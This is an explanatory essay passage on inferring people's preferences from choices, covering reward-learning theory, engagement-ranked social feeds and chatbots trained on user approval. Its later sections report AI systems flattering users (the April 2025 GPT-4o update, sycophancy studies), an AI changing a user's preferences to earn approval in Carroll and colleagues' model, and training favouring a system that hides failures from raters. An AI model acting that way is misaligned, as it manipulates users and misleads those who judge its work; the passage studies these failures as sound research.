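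Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability, because a standard way to apply Occam's razor is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program. If reversing the signs added ten bits, the sensible pair would be about a thousand times more likely than its opposite. But we could also write the sensible planner as one that looks for the largest reward and its opposite as one that looks for the smallest, and in most programming languages these instructions are equally long. Any advantage would then come from small details of the language that have nothing to do with the person. More observations wouldn't change that advantage, because both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

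Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't remove it either, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could build new degenerate pairs that divide the complexity more evenly.

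Yet people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what behaviour is roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. A developer who uses the logit choice rule to learn rewards makes an assumption of this kind, as does one who treats the order of a list as part of the frame.

Evidence from inside the person's head could also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could read the program Alice ran on, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's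 behaviour. We would still have to know what the program's variables stood for, which would be much harder with a brain. But what happens in the head is relevant for this purpose, though it wasn't for Gul and Pesendorfer's.

### Assuming biases and learning them

One response is to build in assumptions about particular biases. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which rewards lose value quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. A common formula for the value of a reward u after a delay d is

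u / (1 + kd),

where a larger k means a more impatient person.

In one of their examples, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose the café meal is worth 10, the doughnut is worth 6, and k is 1. At the start of the walk, the doughnut is three minutes away and the meal is five. Their discounted values are 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so the person heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 6, while the meal is still two minutes away and its discounted value is 10/3 ≈ 3.3. The person gives in, although the meal is worth more to them.

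A model that allows only for random errors would infer from this that the person probably likes doughnuts better, and if they gave in every day, it would assign this a higher and higher probability. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and his colleagues on this failure. The model in that work instead compares combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases by how well each predicts the whole walk. This makes the route useful evidence. If there was another doughnut shop nearer the start, someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would probably have gone there.

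The researchers also asked people to interpret the same kinds of behaviour. Like the model, people explained some of the choices by temptation or false beliefs, not just by what the person liked. This suggests that some of the model's normative assumptions match people's, though those assumptions may still be wrong. The model can only find biases that its designers included.

Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried to learn people's biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated person who moved around a small grid and had a bias, such as short-sightedness. They still needed an assumption to exclude the degenerate pairs. In one version, the system already knew the person's rewards on some tasks, so it could learn the planner from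 those and apply it to the rest. In another, it assumed the person was close to rational, and the network's training started from that assumption.

Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network could only approximate planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit. The researchers concluded that, for now, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

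A chatbot company could copy the version with known rewards by studying how users choose between answers to factual questions, where it knows which answer is right. It could then use the results to correct for users' biases on other questions. But this assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both cases. The company would have to check that assumption, because in the Chinese supermarket study, customers' consistency in one task was a poor predictor of their consistency in another.

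Progress on realistic models of human error has been slow, partly because such models make learning harder. Lindner and El-Assady point out that even B-Pref, a benchmark built to test reward learning on irrational feedback, simulates errors without using human data or research on cognitive biases.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even a very small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward function, contrary to their earlier guess.

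In the letter example, the user who wants a good letter gets 8 from fixing it and 5 from sending it rough. If we give the polished letter a potential of 1,000, the reward for the evening of fixing rises by 900 and the reward for sending the polished letter falls by 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel, so a system that assumes 0.9 can't distinguish the new reward function from the old one. If the user's discount factor is actually 0.91, the changes make fixing worse by 10, and sending the rough letter scores higher under the new reward function. This is a worst case, and a system that favoured reward functions with small values would avoid it, but the user's behaviour can't confirm that assumption either.

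Also in 2024, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang and colleagues, studied raters who see only part of what an AI system has done. If the developer assumes that the raters saw everything, training can favour a system that hides its failures. If the developer knows what the raters saw and how they form beliefs about the rest, the developer can in some cases work out from their feedback how much they value each outcome, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, several different sets of values still fit the feedback equally well.

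## Recommendation feeds that treat use as preference, from 2021

Social media platforms use what people do while scrolling through their feeds to decide what to show them next. These people usually aren't trying to tell anyone anything, whereas people who compare two chatbot answers know they are giving an opinion.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. To build a feed, a platform typically removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates, ranks them and inserts advertisements. It ranks the candidates by predicting how likely the user is to engage with each one in various ways, then combining the predictions into a score.

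To rank posts in April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. It gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27, a post with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.1. It ranks below a post with a 1% chance of each, which scores 0.28.

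The platform makes a revealed-preference assumption when it treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. It has no record of what else the user could have done, and the same is true of data on time spent in a chatbot.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

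In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item in the feed, such as a video, the impulsive self may go straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four parameters:

- v̄ is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it still wants to watch.
- W is what the same time would be worth to the reflective self elsewhere.
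- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability, after each video, that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v̄ − W from each. The impulsive self then watches another p/(1 − p) on average, and each of these costs the reflective self W. So

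average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the reflective self wants five videos. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish.

| p | Videos per session | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

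The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If it foresees a net value of −4, the user stays away, and sessions drop from ten videos to none. This could explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. But a user who thinks p is still 0.8 will open the app, watch 14 videos on average and end up 4 worse off.

The platform can cause this even if it wants only to benefit the user, because it can measure how long a session lasts but not its value to the user. When p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions lengthen from five videos to nine, and the platform concludes that users are happier. Sessions would also average nine videos if p stayed at 0 and better videos raised q to 8/9, but the net value would then be 9 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish the two cases from session lengths alone. If it keeps raising p for as long as sessions get longer, it will settle on 5/6,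 where the user gains nothing from visiting.

### When engagement and value rise together

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the most engagement can differ from the one with the most value in only two ways. The more engaging feed can be more moreish, or it can hold the reflective self's interest for longer with less valuable videos. The second can happen without an impulsive self. Suppose p = 0 and someone wants to learn to fix a tap. Two good videos worth 3 each give a net value of 4. A series of ten worth 1.2 each gives a net value of 2, but five times the engagement.

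Maximising engagement therefore works well if nothing in the feed is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. For example, suppose p is never above 0.1, every video's average value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed has sessions of five videos with a net value of 5. Then, by another of their theorems, maximising engagement would reduce that net value by at most about 0.7.

Videos that tempt people to keep watching can also be better videos. Suppose v̄ rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. Net value first rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, while sessions keep getting longer. A platform would therefore make this user worse off by banning every tempting video or by continually trying to lengthen sessions.

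### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and her co-authors tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The users saw all the posts in random order and said of each one whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

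Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, so time spent was a poor guide to whether people wanted the political posts.

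This doesn't prove that an impulsive self was responsible. People may tell researchers that they dislike angry political posts because it sounds better than admitting they enjoy them. Economists often trust choices over statements for reasons like this.

The kind of engagement also seems to matter. In autumn 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote values that went against the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

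Posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values, but posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats went slightly against their values. Someone who replies to argue with a post may therefore get more posts to argue with, because the algorithm weights replies heavily. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested it causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

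### Paying for fewer options

People's choices can also reveal a conflict between what they want now and what they want later. Someone who expects to give in to temptation might pay to have options removed, which someone who always chose the best option according to one stable ranking would never do.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit immediately.

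Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. The surveys had guided them through setting limits to match their ideal use, so offering the tool without that guidance would probably have had less effect.

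The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using these apps is partly a habit, so a feed can change how much people want to use it later. The researchers combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

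That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers during the first year of the pandemic. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that the effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Short videos have become much more popular since 2020, which may have changed the figures.

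The brief also notes that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Kleinberg's model implies that unwanted use alone can't establish such intent, because a company with good intentions could cause just as much of it.

### Whether the reflective self is the real one

Kleinberg and his co-authors explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. One can object that this is a value judgement. Their formula gives no weight to anything the impulsive self enjoys. When p is 0.9, the impulsive self watches nine extra videos on average. Counting its enjoyment of each as worth 0.5 would raise the net value from −4 to 0.5. We can't determine from session data how much that enjoyment should count.

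Bernheim and Rangel faced the same problem with the person who wants one thing at noon and another at midnight. The phone experiment gives some reason to trust the earlier plan, because many people kept renewing their limits after weeks of using them. Both groups also reported less mindless phone use. But about 42% of participants hadn't wanted to change how much they used their phones, and a platform that cut their use based on what it thought they would want on reflection would be overruling them.

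People can use an app more than they planned and still benefit from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year. Other estimates of the total benefit to users of a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. In the experiment, neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

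Following people's considered wishes can also have effects that others dislike. Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed from the ten posts each user most wanted to see, of the roughly twenty that user had rated. It was less angry than Twitter's feed, but the main difference was that it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side. The pool of posts was small and half came from Twitter's algorithm, so a larger pool might have given a better result.

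### Surveys and breaks

A platform could ask users how satisfied they were after a session and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, once sessions pass a certain length, longer ones are better for the user if q is higher than p and worse if it is lower. A small survey could therefore help a platform decide how far to trust its much larger record of engagement.

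Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking a random sample of users how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions as an extra signal in ranking videos. Users agreed 48.3% of the time when the company's earlier rules identified a video as a match, and 63.2% of the time when the new model did.

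In a test with more than 10 million users, the new signal increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Because both went up, the test doesn't show which one Meta would put first if they conflicted.

*Retentive Relevance*, another study by Meta researchers (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), compared three survey questions about videos: whether the video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and whether they were likely to return for more like it. Only the question about returning clearly improved predictions of who would come back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%, so the researchers used it for ranking. In a 14-day test, this change increased sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced "not interested" reports by 2.6%.

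These are improvements, but asking whether a video was worth the user's time seems closer to what users would ask themselves on reflection. A platform that picks survey questions by how well they predict return visits still treats use as the measure of what people want.

A platform can help users by changing its design, without surveying them. Suppose p is 0.9 in the earlier example, and the platform replaces one video in five with a reminder to take a break. Even if a reminder takes as long as a video, is worth nothing and never satisfies the reflective self's interest, it gives that self a chance to leave. The averages become p = 0.72, q = 0.84 and v̄ = 1.6, and net value rises from −4 to about 1.2. For users with no impulsive self, the same reminders would lower net value from 5 to 3.75, so it would be better to let users choose whether to have them.

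### Teaching the algorithm

Users can also try to influence a feed by refusing what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how patient they have to be for this to work. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm tries to maximise total engagement and learns about the user from what they accept or refuse.

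Suppose a tempting video is worth 8 to the user and a useful one is worth 10, but the tempting one holds their attention for twice as long. Most other users prefer the tempting kind, so the algorithm shows it by default. If the user refuses it once, they get nothing now, but the algorithm works out what they want and shows useful videos from then on. If the user's discount factor is γ per video, refusing is better when

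10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali converts this into a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than 5 videos. A less patient user keeps accepting tempting videos, and the algorithm keeps showing them. If the tempting video were worth 9, the horizon would have to be longer than 10, because the user would gain less from each useful video.

Now suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button that takes 1 unit of effort to press. The user can press it and still watch the tempting video just under half the time. At that rate, the algorithm does better by showing useful videos, even though the tempting one holds attention for twice as long. The user gets about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 now instead of nothing, so they need a horizon of only 3.5 videos.

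The button works because users who like tempting videos have no reason to press it. But the platform has to act on it, because someone who presses it a few times and sees no change may reasonably stop using it. Shirali also assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves and that users know what each video is worth to them.

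## Chatbots trained on approval, and preferences that AI changes, 2024 to 2026

In the models of Kleinberg and Shirali, a feed may show people things they don't want, but using it doesn't change what they want. Samuelson's axiom also assumes that preferences stay the same. That assumption is less plausible for a chatbot that talks to someone every day about their work, health and marriage. Such a chatbot can change what its users want, and training it on their approval may reward it for doing so.

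### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual models of reward learning contain situations, actions the AI can take, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges what the AI does, including beliefs and moods as well as tastes. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change the person's state.

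Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. But one step of conspiracy theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his natural state.

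Suppose the system maximises Bob's total approval, with each step judged by Bob as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where θₜ is Bob's state at step t, aₜ is what the system does, and sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the situations before and after. Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time costs 100 once and earns 100 at each later step, which comes to 100(H − 2).

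| Steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the system plans three or more steps ahead, its best plan is to convert Bob. This follows from adding up his approval as he gives it, so nobody has to program the system to manipulate him.

Bob's two reward functions conflict completely on this plan. The original function assigns −1,000 to ten steps of conspiracy theories, while the converted one assigns that value to ten steps of being left alone. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous because no plan is best under both functions.

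A larger penalty for the conversion only delays it. For a simple class of cases with two reward functions and a permanent change, Carroll and colleagues prove that if average approval is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. If converting Bob were permanent and carried a penalty of a million instead of 100, the gains would exceed the penalty after about 11,000 steps.

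A high total isn't good evidence that the conversion helps Bob. Concluding from the numbers that the converted Bob enjoys his new life enough to make up for the loss requires assuming that 100 to one version of Bob is the same amount as 100 to the other. Comparisons between one person's past and future selves are about as controversial as comparisons between two people. A real system would also have to estimate the numbers from Bob's behaviour, which reflects his biases and passing moods. These problems don't prove that the conversion is bad for him.

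### Whose approval should count?

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives a designer might give the system. The table shows what the system would do with Bob under each one. It assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the system plans at least three steps ahead, except where the objective covers only one step.

| Objective | What it maximises | What happens to Bob | Main fault |
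|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval by the person at each step | Converted | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Approval of every step by the person at the end | Converted | The person's earlier views count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Approval by the person at the start | Left alone | Had he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one |
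| Natural shifts | Approval by the person as they would have become without the system | Left alone | It gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only plans that don't alter how the person's preferences develop | Left alone | It rules out good influence too |
| Myopic reward | Approval of the next step only | Left alone | It ignores later costs |
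| Privileged reward | Approval under one reward function the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide which is correct |
| ParetoUD | Plans that no version of the person ranks below doing nothing, and that can't be improved for one version without hurting another | Left alone | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Most of these objectives leave Bob alone, but several fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt one case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate it once he became one. A system that maximises initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because it judges outcomes by the preferences he had before he tried it. A system can therefore change someone's preferences even when its objective ignores those changes. The natural-shifts and myopic objectives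 fail in the same way with Derek.

The myopic objective can also favor clickbait. Suppose a clickbait headline brings a reward of 2 today but destroys the reader's trust, so every later step brings 0. Honest news brings 1 at every step. A system that considers only the next step picks clickbait, but one that plans three steps ahead picks honest news, because its total reward is 3 rather than 2. A longer planning horizon can therefore prevent some harmful influence, although in Bob's case it makes harmful influence worthwhile.

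The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid all these errors, but they would be of little use to Diana, another character in the paper. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, though she would be glad of it once she started exercising. Under either objective, the trainer would leave her on the sofa. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical.

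They consider RLHF closest to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can earn a high rating by being good or by changing the rater's mind, for instance through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. This analogy depends on simplifying assumptions, so it doesn't show that any particular chatbot manipulates its raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

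OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

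OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

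The job application letter shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives the thorough answer, T, a score of 2 and the flattering answer, F, a score of 1, while the thumbs signal gives T a 1 and F a 3. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the combined scores are

T: 2 − w, and F: 1 + 2w.

Training favours T as long as w is below one third, so a developer who tries setting w to a quarter will see nothing wrong. If another change then shifts a little more influence away from the main signal, training favours F, even though neither change would have caused this alone.

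Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests in which a small number of users tried the update. It measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used the model. The results looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because these users seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong call.

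The votes probably showed which answer users preferred at that moment, since nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that people clicked carelessly or confused the two answers. But a vote for F over T doesn't show whether the praise was deserved, how the user would feel after a month of it, or whether they would still have valued it had they known that the model praised almost everyone. Users were choosing between two answers while OpenAI was choosing between two models, and no user could have learned from a single conversation how indiscriminately one of those models gave praise.

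It is also unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but reported no test in which it removed only that signal.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the second, it added that it would test for flattery and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Blocking releases this way is a clear improvement because it keeps user approval from outweighing all other evidence. Rewarding long-term satisfaction is riskier. According to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, it would penalise flattery that users come to resent, but it would also give the model more time to earn reward from making users want flattery.

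### What flattery does to the person who rates it

Flattery can also affect users' judgement when they rate responses. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

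They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a flattering model or a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising.

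Yet they preferred the model that had this effect, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of that model's answers 9% higher.

A company that trains on ratings like these has the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe with final reward. The conversation makes users more confident that they are right, and confident users will probably judge answers that agree with them to be more accurate, so the ratings partly measure how persuasive the answers were.

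In one of the other experiments, a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. In another, whether people thought the answer came from an AI or a person had no significant effect on either measure. Labeling answers as AI-written or making their tone cooler would therefore probably not help much.

The live experiment measured what people said they would do, so we don't know how many went on to apologise. Because it compared two models, some of the difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. The researchers also couldn't check who had been at fault in each quarrel. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using imagined quarrels in which a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In those experiments, flattery raised people's sense of being right by 62% and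 43%, compared with 25% in the live chats.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Companies usually get a rating before the user has acted on an answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude to look at the stages before and after users act.

They searched for conversations that might lead users to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message for the user to send. A Claude model graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on a four-level scale from no risk to severe risk. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient standard when there are only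 four levels.

Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Risk was much higher on personal topics, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind.

To measure user approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

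| What might be distorted | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users therefore tended to approve of risky conversations, but not of those where they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them.

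The lower ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. People who say they regret following advice tend to press thumbs-down. Someone who followed similar advice and never mentioned it again wouldn't appear in this group.

More worryingly, users who had apparently adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings. A person who believes what Claude told them has no reason to give a low rating, so asking for a rating later might not reveal the error.

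Sharma and colleagues caution against reading too much into the ratings. Users who leave ratings may differ from other users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer from Claude. The grades mostly measure potential rather than actual harm.

Another explanation the researchers suggest is that people may have a robust desire to defer. Users in these conversations often asked Claude directly what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and rarely argued with the reply. Deferring can be sensible, as when people defer to doctors. If someone would still want to hand over a decision after thinking it through, their thumbs-up is a good guide to what they want. But a user who defers because they are frightened and exhausted may also give a thumbs-up.

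High ratings for risky conversations don't necessarily make a trained model riskier, because companies don't train on users' ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answers. The selected answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the average for all the answers. Users seemed to prefer such answers, but the reward model neither favoured them nor screened them out. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

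### Liking it less and wanting it more

To see whether AI changes what people want, researchers need to follow the same people over time and control which AI each person uses. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did both in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, and the participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

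After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people finding the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time, and the rest came from people finding the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

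But at the end of the month, people who had used relationship-seeking versions were more interested in seeking companionship from AI in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjusting for their answers at the start. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and their interest in AI companionship a month later didn't depend on which version they had used.

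The month of companionship had no measurable benefit for people's mental or social health. The difference between the two kinds of AI was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, which is small enough to be due to chance. Relationship-seeking versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this effect also faded over the month.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those companies typically collect for training, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking AI in the long run. Collecting preferences later would reduce this error. But a company that measured success by demand for more conversations could still favour relationship-seeking versions after a month, even though people were enjoying them less by then and using them had not made people healthier.

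Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, 45% increased in both, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use relationship-seeking AI instead of the colder kind, one additional person will come to want it more while liking it less. They measured wanting mainly by asking people about their feelings and intentions, so the trial doesn't show how many went on to use AI companions. It also can't rule out larger benefits or harms for people who are very lonely or unwell.

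### Mistaken preferences and produced ones

The user who picks the boil-wash guide and the converted Bob both choose something that seems bad for them. The first user wants a wearable jumper all along but has a false belief about wool, so the choice doesn't match what they want and their revealed preference is mistaken. Bob's choice of conspiracy theories does match what he now wants. The log records his preference correctly, but the system produced that preference.

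A company can test whether a preference is mistaken by correcting the false belief behind it and offering the choice again. To find out whether the system produced the preference, the company needs to know what the person would have wanted without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way, comparing how a person's reward functions develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing.

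Kirk and colleagues' trial approximates that comparison, using colder versions of the AI instead of no AI. They assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have started with about the same interest in AI companionship, and the 5.8-point difference at the end is very likely due to the AI. Researchers couldn't conclude this from an ordinary log, because people who already want companionship are more likely to seek out a warm chatbot. Even the trial measures only an average effect, so researchers can't use it to determine whether a particular participant would have wanted an AI companion anyway.

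The consistency tests don't help either. If Bob picks ordinary news over conspiracy theories once, and then picks conspiracy theories over news 99 times, his record violates WARP, but those 99 choices are consistent with each other. An analyst would probably dismiss the first choice as a mistake, even though it is the only evidence of what Bob wanted before the system changed him.

In many real cases, a user's preference is partly based on a mistake and partly produced by the AI. If Claude convinces a user of the false belief that their colleagues are spying on them, the user may also come to want more conversations about it. Correcting the belief might or might not remove that desire. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in the cognitive state partly because they doubt that current methods can separate beliefs from preferences.

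### Can choices distinguish persuasion from learning?

The preferences a chatbot produces aren't necessarily bad. Teachers, therapists and friends also change what people want, often for the better. Suppose one user prefers a flattering answer, F, to a thorough one, T, but prefers T after a month of only thorough answers. Another user prefers T at first, but prefers F after a month of only flattery. The two records are identical except for the labels on the answers, yet most people would say that the first user has learned to value criticism and the second has been spoiled by praise.

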